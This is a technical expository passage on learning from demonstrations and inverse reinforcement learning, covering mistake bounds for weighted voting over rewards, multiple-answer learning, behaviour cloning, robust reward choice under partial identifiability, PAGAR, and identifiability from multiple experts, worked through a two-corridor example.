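Joshi and colleagues prove that learning can also fail after an obvious repair, which is to shrink the class to one policy per reward, the one that chooses evenly among all the right answers. Soft optimality treats ties in the same way. Suppose there is one question, with 100 right answers under reward A and 101 under reward B, and only one answer is right under both. B is the true reward, and the demonstrator always gives the shared answer. The even policy for A gives that answer with probability 1/100,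 and the even policy for B gives it with probability 1/101. Maximum likelihood therefore chooses the policy for A, which is right only once in a hundred attempts. More data strengthens the preference for A, and 1,000 demonstrations are about 21,000 times as probable under A as under B.

The assumption of an even split causes this failure. Plain copying would have repeated the shared answer every time and always been correct. The two examples therefore prove that a small reward class alone does not guarantee that maximum likelihood succeeds, but not that fine-tuning on correct answers must fail.

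### A weighted vote among the rewards

The learner can look for answers that many of the remaining rewards accept instead of settling on one reward. In the simplest version, a majority vote, it discards any reward that rejects a demonstrated answer, then gives the answer that most of the remaining rewards accept. If some answer is right under all of them, the learner gives that answer, which must also be right under the true reward. If there is no such answer, whatever the demonstrator does next will eliminate at least one reward. The learner therefore makes at most |R| − 1 mistakes, where |R| is the number of rewards in the class. For some classes it makes nearly half that many, so a class of a million rewards could lead to almost half a million mistakes.

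Joshi and colleagues reduce this to 19 by giving the rewards unequal votes. Every reward starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the learner does the following:

1. Give the answer whose supporters, the rewards that accept it, have the largest total weight.
2. Observe the demonstrator's answer.
3. Set the weight of every reward that rejects the demonstrator's answer to 0. Double the weight of every reward that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's. Leave the other weights alone.

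The learner never receives feedback on whether its answer was right. It doubles the weight of some rewards as a precaution, because if the answer was wrong, the true reward is among them.

In the example with r₀ and r₀₁, the answer 0 has total weight 2 and the answer 1 has weight 1. The learner answers 0, the demonstrator does the same, and no weight changes. This repeats for every question, so the learner makes no mistakes, but it never finds out whether 1 would also have been right. In the example with 100 and 101 answers, the shared answer has weight 2 and every other answer has weight 1, so the learner again chooses correctly.

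Neither example needs the doubling step, but a version of the corridor task does. Suppose three rules are possible: only the left corridor is acceptable, only the right one is, or both are. Each rule starts with a weight of 1, so each corridor has a total weight of 2. The learner happens to go right, and the expert goes left. "Only right" drops to 0, "only left" doubles to 2 and "both" stays at 1. The left corridor now has a weight of 3 against 1, so the learner goes left from then on. If the expert later goes right, "only left" also drops to 0, and the learner may use either corridor. The learner never treats a nine-to-one split as evidence that left is better.

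The proof of the mistake bound takes only a few lines. In any round, let A be the total weight of the rewards that accept only the demonstrator's answer, B the weight of those that accept only the learner's, C the weight of those that accept both, and D the weight of those that accept neither. The learner chose the answer with the most support, so B + C ≥ A + C, and therefore B ≥ A. The update doubles A, keeps C and removes B and D. The new total is

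2A + C ≤ A + B + C ≤ A + B + C + D,

so the total weight never rises above its starting value of |R|. The true reward accepts every demonstration, which means that its weight never drops to 0, and it doubles with each mistake. After M mistakes it has a weight of 2ᴹ, which cannot exceed the total. Hence

2ᴹ ≤ |R|, or M ≤ log₂|R|.

For a million rewards, log₂|R| is 19.9.

The bound holds for any sequence of questions and any way of choosing among right answers, even one that changes from day to day, so the algorithm needs no model of how the expert breaks ties. However, it doesn't recover the expert's intent. Joshi and colleagues stress that the rewards such a method uses along the way need not be the true reward, or even explain the demonstrations. In the example with r₀ and r₀₁, the two rewards end with equal weights, although only one is correct.

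### How many demonstrations are enough?

To get a policy for new questions, Joshi and colleagues run the algorithm once through the demonstrations and save the policy it uses at each step. The final policy picks one of the saved policies at random for each new question. If the algorithm makes few mistakes during this run, most of the saved policies will be good.

If the demonstrator is always optimal, the number of demonstrations needed is of the order of

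(log|R| + log(1/δ)) / ε.

If the demonstrator can be arbitrarily bad, the ε in the denominator becomes ε². With an imperfect demonstrator, the update must also reduce weights without setting them to 0, because some of the demonstrations may be unacceptable under the true reward.

With a million rewards, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the theorem gives about 38,000 demonstrations for an optimal demonstrator, about 530,000 for one whose value is within 0.01 of the best possible, and about 46 million if nothing is known about the demonstrator's quality. These are worst-case figures, and many tasks should need far fewer. Syed and Schapire's game, adapted to this setting, already gave the 1/ε² rate, so the theorem improves on it only when the demonstrator is good. The formula doesn't include the number of possible answers, which matters for proofs and essays because they have so many possible answers.

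### Giving two answers instead of one

Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, found that the 1/ε² rate disappears if the learner may give two or more answers and only the best one counts. Programmers often evaluate code-writing models this way, using a metric called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

Their illustration uses one question with two possible answers, a and b, only one of which is right. The demonstrator gives the right answer with probability ½ + 2ε, which is 52% when ε = 0.01. A learner that can give only one answer has to identify the more common one. To be right 95% of the time, it needs about 1,700 demonstrations when ε is 0.01 and about 170,000 when ε is 0.001. A learner that can give two answers needs no demonstrations, because it can give both a and b.

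In larger problems, the learner can't list every possible answer, so it has to choose a few that satisfy as many plausible rewards as possible. Chakraborty and Ma's algorithm picks answers one at a time, each time choosing the one with the most support among the rewards that earlier answers failed to satisfy. When rewards are right-or-wrong, the algorithm then multiplies the weight of any reward that only the demonstrator satisfied by 1 + k/4, where k is the number of answers (so 1.5 for two answers), and the weight of any reward that only the learner satisfied by 3/4. No weight reaches 0, so a bad demonstration cannot eliminate the true reward.

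They consider two ways of judging the result. Standard evaluation requires the learner to do as well as the demonstrator under one unknown reward, fixed before training. Robust evaluation requires one learned policy to do as well as the demonstrator under every reward in the class at once. It suits cases where several rewards plausibly describe what people want, such as one that favours short explanations and one that favours detailed ones. The table gives the worst-case number of demonstrations needed for an arbitrary demonstrator, leaving out constant factors.

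| Answers allowed | Standard evaluation | Robust evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| One | (log\|R\| + log(1/δ)) / ε² | (log\|R\| + log(1/δ)) / ε² |
| k, where k is 2 or more | (log\|R\| / log k + log(1/δ)) / ε | (log\|R\| + log(1/δ)) / ε |

Allowing a second answer changes ε² to ε under both standard and robust evaluation. Under standard evaluation, allowing more answers also shrinks the log|R| term, which is divided by four when the number of answers goes from 2 to 16. Under robust evaluation, this extra reduction can disappear when ε is small compared with 1/k.

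The comparison favours the learner because it sets the best of several answers against the demonstrator's only one. Using the best answer still requires a way to identify it. A test suite can do this for computer programs and a proof checker for formal proofs, but a robot at the entrance cannot take both corridors and keep the better result. Chakraborty and Ma leave open how much value an imperfect checker would lose.

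### The case for copying the expert

The strongest defence of maximum likelihood comes from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. They assume that the expert belongs to a known policy class Π, and they allow tasks with many steps. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, they prove that the learner's expected return falls short of the expert's by at most

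8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R here is the range of possible returns and n is the number of demonstrated runs. With a million policies, returns between 0 and 1, and the same ε and δ as before, about 14,000 runs are enough. The length of the runs makes no difference.

An expert whose behaviour varies adds a term proportional to √(σ² · log(|Π|/δ) / n), where σ² measures how much the expert's choices differ in value. For the walker who goes left nine times in ten, σ² is 0, because both corridors are worth 7. If the left corridor were worth 9 and the walker still went right one time in ten, σ² would be 0.36. Under this theory, variation in the expert's behaviour slows learning only when it affects value. Several optimal solutions are therefore no obstacle to maximum likelihood, provided that the policy class includes the expert's way of choosing among them.

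The disagreement with Joshi and colleagues is about whether that condition is realistic. A neural network with N parameters of 32 bits each has at most 2³²ᴺ possible settings, whether it writes answers or scores them, so a policy class and a reward class can be equally large. It is hard to believe that a policy class contains a policy matching the exact probability of every phrase a human expert might use. But when the demonstrations come from another language model of the same design, some setting of the learner's parameters reproduces that model exactly, so the condition holds.

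Copying also preserves qualities of the expert's answers that nobody specified. If two policies give nearly the same distribution of answers, their values are nearly equal under every reward between 0 and 1. A learner that matches the expert's value has this guarantee only for the rewards in its class. If those rewards measure only the accuracy of a medical answer, the learner may match the expert's accuracy but answer in a tone that frightens the patient.

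Output format is a practical example. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a model that did not reliably put its reasoning and final answer inside the required tags, which made grading ambiguous. Fine-tuning on examples taught it the format before reinforcement learning began. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a search agent needed the same preparation before its output was well-formed enough to grade. An engineer could write the format into the reward as a requirement for an acceptable answer, but would have to think of it first, whereas a model that copies examples picks it up from them. *What Broke & Why* also points out that a model trained by copying does not learn why the expert's path was good and can at best equal the expert.

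In other cases the proportions matter. An architect who simulates a crowd to decide how wide the doors should be needs walkers who split nine to one. A simulation in which everyone goes right would show valid routes but lead the architect to make the doors the wrong width. Joshi and colleagues accept that the distribution may matter for some questions, such as those without a clear consensus. They argue that a model should then give one fuller answer that expresses its uncertainty, rather than try to reproduce a population's answers. That is good advice for a model answering a reader's question, but it doesn't help the architect, because each simulated walker has to choose a door.

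For a mathematics problem with a reliable marking scheme, though, matching value is clearly the better target.

### When the reward class is infinite or wrong

A bound of log₂|R| mistakes is useless for an infinite class. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) replaces it with a quantity calculated from trees of possible questions and answers. This quantity gives the best achievable mistake bound for any class. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows that for some infinite classes, no number of demonstrations is enough.

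In one of their examples, every question has three possible answers, two of which are right. Under most of the rules in the class, 1 is always right, and the other right answer varies between 2 and 3 without any pattern. Under the one remaining rule, 2 and 3 are always right. If the demonstrator never answers 1, the data may be a patternless mixture of 2s and 3s under either kind of rule.

On a new question, answering 1 is a mistake if the remaining rule is true, while answering 2 or 3 is a mistake half the time if 1 is always right. The best compromise is to answer 1 a third of the time, which gives an error rate of one third either way, and no number of demonstrations can lower that rate. But asking once whether 1 is correct would show which case holds, and the learner could then give the same answer to every question without making a mistake.

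This is consistent with the theorem for finite classes. With 1,000 questions, the class contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰ + 1 rules, so log₂|R| is about 1,000 and the theorem allows a mistake on every question.

Even when demonstrations are sufficient, an infinite class can require many of them. Hanneke and colleagues prove that if each question has up to ℓ right answers, the number of demonstrations may have to grow as 1/εˡ. With three right answers, halving ε can then require eight times as many demonstrations. It would require roughly twice as many if the learner saw all the right answers to each training question.

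The class may also not contain the truth. Suppose it has three rules, which accept the answers {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. But in reality, 1 and 2 are both acceptable two thirds of the time, and only 3 is acceptable the rest of the time. If the demonstrator chooses evenly among the acceptable answers, each answer appears in a third of the demonstrations. The demonstrations would look the same if the pair that is usually acceptable were {1, 3} or {2, 3}, so the learner has to guess. Averaged across the three possibilities, it is wrong four times in nine, while someone who knew the usual pair would be wrong one time in three. Hanneke and colleagues prove that this gap of one ninth remains however many demonstrations the learner sees, adapting an argument by Pour and colleagues.

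Pour and colleagues also show that if the learner finds out whether each of its answers was right, its average disadvantage per question shrinks towards zero over time, even when the class is wrong.

They separately object to a measure of online performance from Joshi and colleagues' work. The measure judges the learner by whichever reward in the class accepts the most demonstrations. A reward that accepts every possible answer always meets this criterion, and every learner looks perfect under it. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the guarantees described above, which hold for the true reward as long as it is in the class.

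### Single decisions and the cost of computing them

Joshi and colleagues treat a whole written answer as one action. This is reasonable for text because the words chosen so far determine the next state. The same reasoning extends to any task in which each action has only one possible outcome, but not to a robot whose wheels sometimes slip. Syed and Schapire's method covers random outcomes if the learner knows their probabilities, and Foster and colleagues' guarantee covers them without that knowledge.

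Computation is a more serious obstacle. The algorithm stores a weight for every reward in the class. A scoring network with only two 32-bit parameters would need 2⁶⁴ weights, or about 18 billion billion, and language models have billions of parameters. The learner must also search all possible answers for the one with the most support. Joshi and colleagues expect that heuristic versions could be practical, but leave open whether they would do better than ordinary fine-tuning. Chakraborty and Ma don't know whether their guarantees still hold when the search and the weights are only approximate.

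All the guarantees for new questions also assume that they come from the same source as the training questions. A learner that has narrowed its rules down to "only left" and "both" will keep going left, which is fine in the original building. Neither rule depends on the number of steps, so the learner will still go left after a builder lengthens that corridor.

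## When many rewards fit the demonstrations, which policy should be used in a new setting?

Suppose a builder adds two steps to the left corridor. The left route now returns −5 + 10 = 5 and the right route still returns 7, so the expert in the two-corridor example would go right. A learner that assumed soft optimality and inferred b = 2.20 values the left route at 7.20, so it goes left and earns two points less under the true reward than it would by going right. The same learned reward led to no loss in the original building.

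It is harder to blame the learner when all ten recorded runs go left, because any b of 0 or more then fits under exact optimality. In the altered building, an expert with b = 0 would take the right corridor and an expert with b = 3 would take the left one (8 against 7), but both could have produced the same ten runs.

In the altered building, the learner has to pick a corridor without knowing b. Suppose it knows that the expert would walk at most three extra steps to stay on the left, so b lies between 0 and 3.

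### Best case, worst case and average

In their paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods by how they make this choice. They compare policies by regret, the best possible return under a given reward minus the policy's own return.

Best-case methods train a policy on an arbitrary reward from the feasible set, which works well if that reward is the expert's. Formally, they select the policy with the smallest regret under the most favourable feasible reward. Both routes have zero regret by that measure, left under b = 3 and right under b = 0, so the outcome depends on which reward the solver returns.

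Maximum margin selects b = 3, the largest value allowed, and its policy goes left. Lazzati and Metelli put it in a separate group of "heuristic" methods, close to the best-case ones, and consider it justified mainly for imitation.

Worst-case methods choose the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible, a rule known as minimax regret. Average-case methods give each feasible reward a weight and minimise the average regret. With equal weights for all values of b from 0 to 3, the lengthened corridor gives these results:

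| Policy | Regret if b = 0 | Regret if b = 3 | Largest regret | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Left with probability 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Under the worst-case rule, a learner that must commit to one route takes the right-hand one. If it can choose between the routes at random, it goes left one time in three, because this makes the two regrets equal and any other proportion would make one of them larger. Under the average-case rule, the learner always takes the right-hand route.

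Minimising average regret is the same as maximising return under the average reward, as in Bayesian IRL. Here the average b is 1.5, so left is worth 6.5 and right is worth 7.

Lazzati and Metelli regard best-case methods as overly optimistic, worst-case methods as potentially too conservative, and averaging as a reasonable compromise. In this building, the average-case rule and the single-route version of the worst-case rule both agree with the true reward. This is partly luck, because if the builder had added only one step, both rules would have selected the left route, while the expert with b = 0 would still have gone right.

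The limit on b matters just as much. If it were 5 instead of 3, both rules would go left even with two added steps. Because the range starts at 0, both compare the number of added steps with half the upper limit, and the ten runs give no information about that limit. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge the problem for the worst-case rule. Without a bound on the rewards, every policy can have infinite regret, but it isn't clear what bias a particular bound introduces.

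None of the rules can correct a wrong model of behaviour. Given the nine-to-one record, every rule has the learner go right if it assumes exact optimality and left if it assumes soft optimality with λ = 1.

### How much could the wrong choice cost?

A clear advantage of the worst-case rule is that it also gives an estimate of the possible loss. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that methods which pick an arbitrary feasible reward give no indication of whether the result is safe to deploy. They propose calculating the largest loss that remains after the best possible choice, which they call the "uninformativeness" of the data for a given purpose.

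If the builder adds e steps to the left corridor, with e between 0 and 3, the uninformativeness of the ten left runs is e(3 − e)/3. It is zero in the original building and 0.67 after one or two added steps. It returns to zero after three, because no b in the allowed range would then justify the detour. The same ten runs are therefore enough for some new buildings but not for others. When the uninformativeness is too high, Lazzati and Metelli advise collecting more data or, if none is available, accepting a weaker guarantee.

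Their experiment uses a three-lane road. A simulated person, Alice, values a ball on the road at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The learner has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, and the true answer is 0.39. From one demonstration and five comparisons, it can tell only that the answer is between −0.62 and 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which is wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

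The range includes negative numbers, so the data don't show which policy Alice prefers. The midpoint halves the largest possible error, but a user choosing between the two policies would do better to look at the whole range.

Choosing a policy for a new environment is harder than estimating one number, and the algorithm in the robustness paper does not choose one. According to the centroid paper, the worst-case search is generally hard to compute because it has to maximise a convex function, which can peak at any corner of the feasible set. The corridor example has only two corners, b = 0 and b = 3, but a task with hundreds of unknown rewards may have too many corners to check.

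Syed and Schapire's game also guards against the worst reward and is easier to solve, but it measures the learner against the expert's own performance. That comparison isn't available in the lengthened building, where nobody has recorded the expert. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the worst-case loss across a chosen set of environments, and the bound shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. In environments outside that set, a bias can remain in any respect that the chosen environments didn't cover.

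### An average that treats all policies alike

Averaging needs weights. The usual choice gives equal weight to every reward whose entries lie between −1 and 1, which looks neutral but isn't.

Suppose a left door leads to one shelf and a right door leads to two, and each shelf's reward is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. The probability that the best shelf is behind the right door is two in three. Before seeing any demonstrations, a learner with this prior therefore expects the expert to go right. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the same kind of bias can occur under all three standard models of behaviour.

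They replace the prior with one that gives every deterministic policy the same weight. The construction relies on a way of writing any reward that makes a given policy optimal:

r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] + A(s, a).

The advantage of an action, A(s, a), is Q(s, a) − V(s). It is zero for the action the policy takes and zero or negative for every other action. Lazzati and Metelli limit V and A instead of r. A can range from some negative limit to zero, whichever policy the expert demonstrated, and V can range equally far above and below zero. Once they correct for how transitions stretch the space of rewards, every policy gets an equal share of that space.

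This also makes the average, or centroid, easy to calculate. V averages to zero, and the advantage of each action the expert didn't take averages to half its limit. Rescaling leaves a very simple reward:

- 1 for the expert's action in a state the expert visited,
- 0 for any other action in such a state,
- 1/k for each of the k actions in a state the expert never visited, where any of them could be the best.

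Under soft optimality, the centroid is log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. Under Boltzmann rationality, it is log π(a|s) minus the log-probability of the expert's most frequent action in that state. In both cases, Lazzati and Metelli assume that the expert can reach every state.

The first version needs little data, because the learner only has to see each of the expert's states once. If the expert visits 50 states and the rarest appears in 5% of runs, the learner has a 95% probability of recovering the centroid exactly from about 140 sufficiently long runs. If the model of behaviour is right, a policy trained on the centroid is also optimal for the expert's reward in the original environment.

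But in the lengthened building, the centroid gives a different answer from the average b of 1.5. Suppose the walker can only step forward from each square and stays at the goal after arriving. The left route then earns 1 at every step, and the right route earns 0 at the entrance and 1 afterwards. The learner goes left, and would do so even if the left corridor had thirty steps.

The average b gave a better answer because it was used with the step cost and the goal reward. The centroid includes neither, since Lazzati and Metelli designed it for a learner that knows only the demonstrations. Averaging over everything unknown removes all information about the goal and leaves a record of what the expert did.

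Their simulations support this. An expert moves right for a few squares on a 10×10 grid and then stops. In the new grid, each arrow action moves the agent in the opposite direction. The policy trained on the centroid closely resembles a "mimic" policy, which matches the expert's old state-action frequencies as nearly as the new grid allows. The main difference is that the mimic gives more weight to states the expert visited often, while the centroid treats all visited states equally. Results were similar for experts with random behaviour.

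The comparison is between one policy and another, so it doesn't show whether either would satisfy the expert in the new grid. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that Fu and colleagues had found the logarithmic reward unreliable after a change of environment. They defend it as the reward that minimises average error when no further assumptions are available. That defence is fair if the learner knows nothing else, but most engineers know at least that a robot should reach its goal.

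The prior treats policies equally in the environment where the expert acted, but it may not do so in the new one. The method also works, so far, only when the states can be listed in a table.

Kim and colleagues cite the centroid as a related idea, but they choose the feasible reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy assumed to be much worse, such as random behaviour. In the corridor example, an expert who always goes left earns 7 + b and a walker who tosses a coin earns 7 + b/2. The difference is b/2, so this method picks b = 3 and goes left, as maximum margin does. If b = 0, the assumption that the baseline is much worse is false, because the coin-tosser earns as much as the expert.

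The rule did well where the assumption held. Kim and colleagues used a 20×20 grid with 20 portals, where each new demonstrator knew the right action at one more portal than the last. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible return under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to twenty, this shortfall dropped from 0.428 to 0.002 with their method and from 0.594 to 0.330 with a maximum-entropy method. They evaluated each reward in the environment that supplied the demonstrations, so these figures don't measure transfer.

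### What makes a reward right for a task?

The rules so far are meant to find the expert's reward, or a compromise among rewards that could be the expert's. In *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Li (2024) think this is the wrong goal if the aim is to complete a task. A policy can be good enough for the task without being optimal under the expert's reward, and the reward that best fits the demonstrations may not describe the task at all.

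They define a task by a set of possible policies, an ordering of those policies from worse to better, and a subset that is acceptable. The ordering may leave some policies unranked, but every acceptable policy must rank at least as high as every unacceptable one. A reward r is task-aligned if every unacceptable policy has a lower expected return than the worst acceptable policy:

U_r(π) < the smallest U_r(π′) over all acceptable π′, for every unacceptable π,

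where U_r(π) is the expected return of π under r.

This is a strict requirement. Suppose only three-step routes are acceptable in the original building, and a walker can waste steps by pausing. With b = 2.20, going left and pausing for two steps is unacceptable but returns 7.20, more than the 7 returned by the acceptable route on the right. The reward is therefore misaligned, even though its best policy, going left without pausing, is acceptable and returns 9.20.

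If policies can waste only whole steps and never vary from run to run, any b between −1 and 1 is aligned. If a policy can pause in an arbitrarily small fraction of runs, such as one in a thousand, only b = 0 is aligned. For any positive b, a policy that goes left and pauses rarely enough is unacceptable but still scores higher than one that goes right without wasting any steps.

The definition is stricter than necessary for a robot that will only work in the original building, because only the top of the ranking matters there, but the strictness is useful if the robot may be moved. Walking left with two wasted steps has the same return as walking left through a corridor that is two steps longer. A reward that ranks the walk with wasted steps above the right corridor will therefore also send the robot down the longer left corridor.

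### Training against the least favourable reward

A learner can't check whether a reward is aligned without knowing which policies are acceptable. Zhou and Li therefore train a policy to do well under many candidate rewards, hoping that at least one is aligned.

Their simplest theorem shows why this can work. Suppose ten of 100 policies are acceptable. An aligned reward ranks those ten above the rest. If a policy ranks in the top nine under every candidate reward, and at least one candidate is aligned, the policy must be acceptable, even if the learner doesn't know which candidate is aligned.

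PAGAR, short for Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward, turns this idea into an algorithm. The first version, *PAGAR* (2023), already considered only rewards under which the demonstrations score highly. The protagonist is the policy the user wants, and the antagonist is a second policy that shows what return is possible under the current reward. Each round has four steps:

1. Collect runs from both policies.
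2. Train the antagonist to maximise the current reward.
3. Train the protagonist to do the same, using the antagonist's runs as well as its own.
4. Change the reward to widen the antagonist's lead over the protagonist, with a penalty if the demonstrations no longer score well enough.

A reward is a candidate if its score is at least a threshold δ. In the simplest version, the score is the return of the demonstrations minus the best return any policy can get under that reward. With a negative δ, the candidates include rewards under which the expert is not optimal.

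PAGAR is therefore a minimax regret method, like the worst-case rule above, but its candidate set can be wider than the feasible set. It also avoids the exact search that makes the worst-case rule hard to compute. The antagonist only approximates the best policy, and the reward changes a little at a time, so the theorems about the exact minimax solution don't automatically apply to what the program finds.

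The main theorem depends on slack, the gap between the best and worst acceptable returns. Suppose that in the lengthened building a policy is acceptable if it averages at most four steps. Under b = 0, the best policy returns 7 and the worst acceptable one returns 6, so the slack is one point. The mixed policy that goes left a third of the time has a regret of at most 0.67 under every candidate, so it returns at least 6.33 under b = 0. It averages 3.67 steps and is therefore acceptable.

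If only three-step walks are acceptable, there is no slack and the argument fails. The same mixed policy still has the smallest possible worst-case regret, but it takes five steps in a third of its runs, so it doesn't do the task. Zhou and Li's conditions rule this case out because they require a positive gap under every aligned candidate. Zhou and Li suggest that the conditions are easier to meet when a task has a binary outcome, such as reaching a target or not.

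### How PAGAR performed

Zhou and Li tested the method in two kinds of small maze, where any route to the target counts as a success. One had a locked door, and the other had a wall the agent had to find its way past. The layout changed in every run, and the agent could see only a small area in front of it. These mazes are good tests of whether a learner finds an acceptable solution, because copying the expert's moves from one layout doesn't work in another.

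With ten demonstrations, GAIL and VAIL (a variant of GAIL that limits how much information the discriminator can use) learned good policies in fewer practice steps when PAGAR was added. The advantage over VAIL remained with a single demonstration.

The transfer test used ten demonstrations from the maze with one wall. The learners then trained in mazes with more walls and in a layout of four rooms, without any new demonstrations. PAGAR did better than GAIL, VAIL and IQ-Learn, which learns Q-values directly from demonstrations. This result is the most relevant to a new setting, although all the mazes share the same goal of reaching a marked square. The experiment didn't include an expert with a habit that might be mistaken for part of the task, such as always using the left-hand gap when two are equally close.

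Zhou and Li combined PAGAR with RECOIL, an existing method, for offline control of simulated robots, where the learner can't practise. The table gives the average and spread of scores over four repeats.

| Simulated robot | RECOIL | With PAGAR |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 106.87 ± 2.69 | 111.16 ± 0.51 |
| HalfCheetah | 80.84 ± 17.62 | 92.94 ± 0.10 |
| Walker2d | 108.40 ± 0.04 | 108.40 ± 0.12 |
| Ant | 113.34 ± 2.78 | 121 ± 5.86 |

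Performance did not improve on Walker2d. The improvement was largest on HalfCheetah, but it was smaller than the variation in RECOIL's results between repeats, so the clearest benefit there is consistency.

When the robots could practise, PAGAR reached about the same final performance as GAIL and VAIL in fewer iterations. It needed half as many on HalfCheetah, but each iteration trains two policies, so the computation may not have halved. The similar final performance fits Zhou and Li's expectation that PAGAR helps most when success is all or nothing, because running has no threshold for success and a slightly faster run is only slightly better.

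### Setting the threshold without knowing the task

The theorems assume that the candidate set contains an aligned reward. Whether it does depends on δ. Zhou and Li show how badly IRL can fail in a small example where an agent chooses between two actions. The first always reaches the target, and the second reaches it only about a quarter of the time but tends to pass through another state on the way. The task is to reach the target at least half the time. The reward that best fits the demonstrations gives all its weight to the other state, so ordinary maximum-entropy IRL always takes the second action and fails the task.

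PAGAR also fails when δ is close to its maximum of about 2.8, because the candidate set then contains little besides that best-fitting reward. As δ falls, the policy takes the second action less often, and it succeeds for any δ below 1.1.

The lengthened corridor gives a similar result. The ten recorded runs are worth 7 + b. The antagonist trains in the new building, where the best return is the larger of 5 + b and 7, so a reward's score is the smaller of b and 2. For δ between 0 and 2, the candidates are the values of b from δ to 3. If we ignore entropy bonuses, the minimax policy goes left with probability 1/(3 − δ), which is 1 at δ = 2, 1/2 at δ = 1 and 1/3 at δ = 0.

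A lower δ is better for the expert with b = 0 but worse for an expert with b = 3, who wants the robot to stay on the left. Both experts produce the same ten runs, so no way of setting δ from those runs can be right for both.

Zhou and Li recommend starting with a narrow candidate set and adjusting it according to how well the learned policy performs. In the maze experiments, they set δ to 0.8 for VAIL and 1.2 for GAIL. Most of the robot experiments used the maximum δ, which makes the candidate set narrowest. Adjusting δ by results is sensible, but it requires someone to judge whether a policy is acceptable, which adds information about the task that the demonstrations didn't contain.

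Kim and colleagues' method needs a similar number, an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. When nobody knows this limit, they suggest starting with a high one and lowering it while monitoring performance on validation data. In the corridor task, validation in the original building would give no information about b, because both routes succeed there whether b is 0 or 3.

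## What further evidence separates the expert's intent from habit?

More left runs through the original building would add nothing to what we learned about b from the first ten, but a single run could add a lot if the left corridor were one step longer. Assuming the expert is exactly optimal, turning right would then mean that b is at most 1, and still going left would mean that b is at least 1.

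### Two environments or two discount factors

Under soft optimality, a policy determines the reward except for an arbitrary function v of the state. Now suppose the learner sees two policies for the same reward, from two environments or from experts with different discount factors. Each policy has its own unknown function, v₁ or v₂, but both must give the same reward:

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)].

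With n states and k actions, this gives nk equations for 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two settings differ enough, the equations either determine the reward up to an added constant or have no solution, in which case no single reward explains both policies. The settings differ enough if the equations without the two policy terms hold only when v₁ or v₂ is constant.

A second discount factor helps separate intent from habit because a false bonus and a later penalty that cancel out under one discount factor don't cancel out under the other.

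Cao and colleagues tested whether observing the expert's policy under a second discount factor, γ, reveals the true reward. They used a randomly generated task with ten states and five actions, and gave their program the exact policy and transition probabilities, so a lack of data could not explain any failure. With only the policy for γ = 0.95, the program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, it consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant from six random starting points, apart from small numerical errors.

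*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns the condition into a computable test. The coefficients of v₁ and v₂ form a matrix with 2n columns, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1. All 100 random tasks with 18 states and five actions passed, with a rank of 35. A grid of 100 squares also passed when the two experts moved with different amounts of randomness. If the transition probabilities are estimated, the test needs a safety margin, because small errors can change the rank.

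Observing more experts cannot fully identify the reward if the state includes something the agent cannot affect, such as the weather. An extra 5 points of reward on every rainy day would never change what an expert does, so the expert's behaviour cannot reveal it. This ambiguity is harmless as long as nobody can control the weather.

The same paper therefore gives a weaker sufficient condition for using a learned reward in a third environment, which is that an expert there would reveal nothing new about the reward. In a grid with wind, four experts left the reward ambiguous, but the learned reward still gave the optimal policy under a wind pattern that none of them had faced. In a model of company investment with 400 states, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of three accounting quantities made it exactly identifiable.

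These results all assume that the experts are softly optimal, and the corridor example shows why that matters. A second discount factor would not help there, because the routes are equally long and stay tied at any discount factor, and the habit stays the same. With λ = 1, the learner would infer b = 2.20 from both records, and their agreement would seem to confirm that value.

Lengthening the left corridor by one step works better because it breaks the tie. If b were 2.20, the expert would still go left 77% of the time, and the probability of ten right runs in a row would be about one in two million. The actual expert always goes right. No value of b fits both buildings well, so the learner's model of behaviour is wrong. Fitting one value to all twenty runs anyway would give b = 0.29.

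This conclusion depends on knowing the step cost. If the extra square could have any reward, the learner could keep b = 2.20 and infer that the expert wants to avoid that square.

### Offering the expert a trade

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) let the learner choose the tasks. They split the reward into the person's hidden part θ, which is the same in every task, and a known part R, which is specific to each task. If the learner can set R, it can find θ by binary search.

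In the corridor example, the learner could offer a bonus for going right. Suppose it knows that b is between 0 and 3 and first offers 1.5 points. If the expert goes right, b is at most 1.5, so the next offer is 0.75. If the expert goes left, b is at least 1.5, so the next offer is 2.25. Nine offers narrow the range to 0.006. An expert with b = 0 accepts every offer, while an expert with b = 2 refuses the first and accepts the second.

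The number of tasks needed grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the accepted error, and doesn't depend on the number of states, because one task can test them all. In each state, the person can either stay and keep collecting its reward, θ + R, or leave for a reference state worth 0. Staying shows that θ + R is at least 0 there, and leaving shows that it is at most 0.

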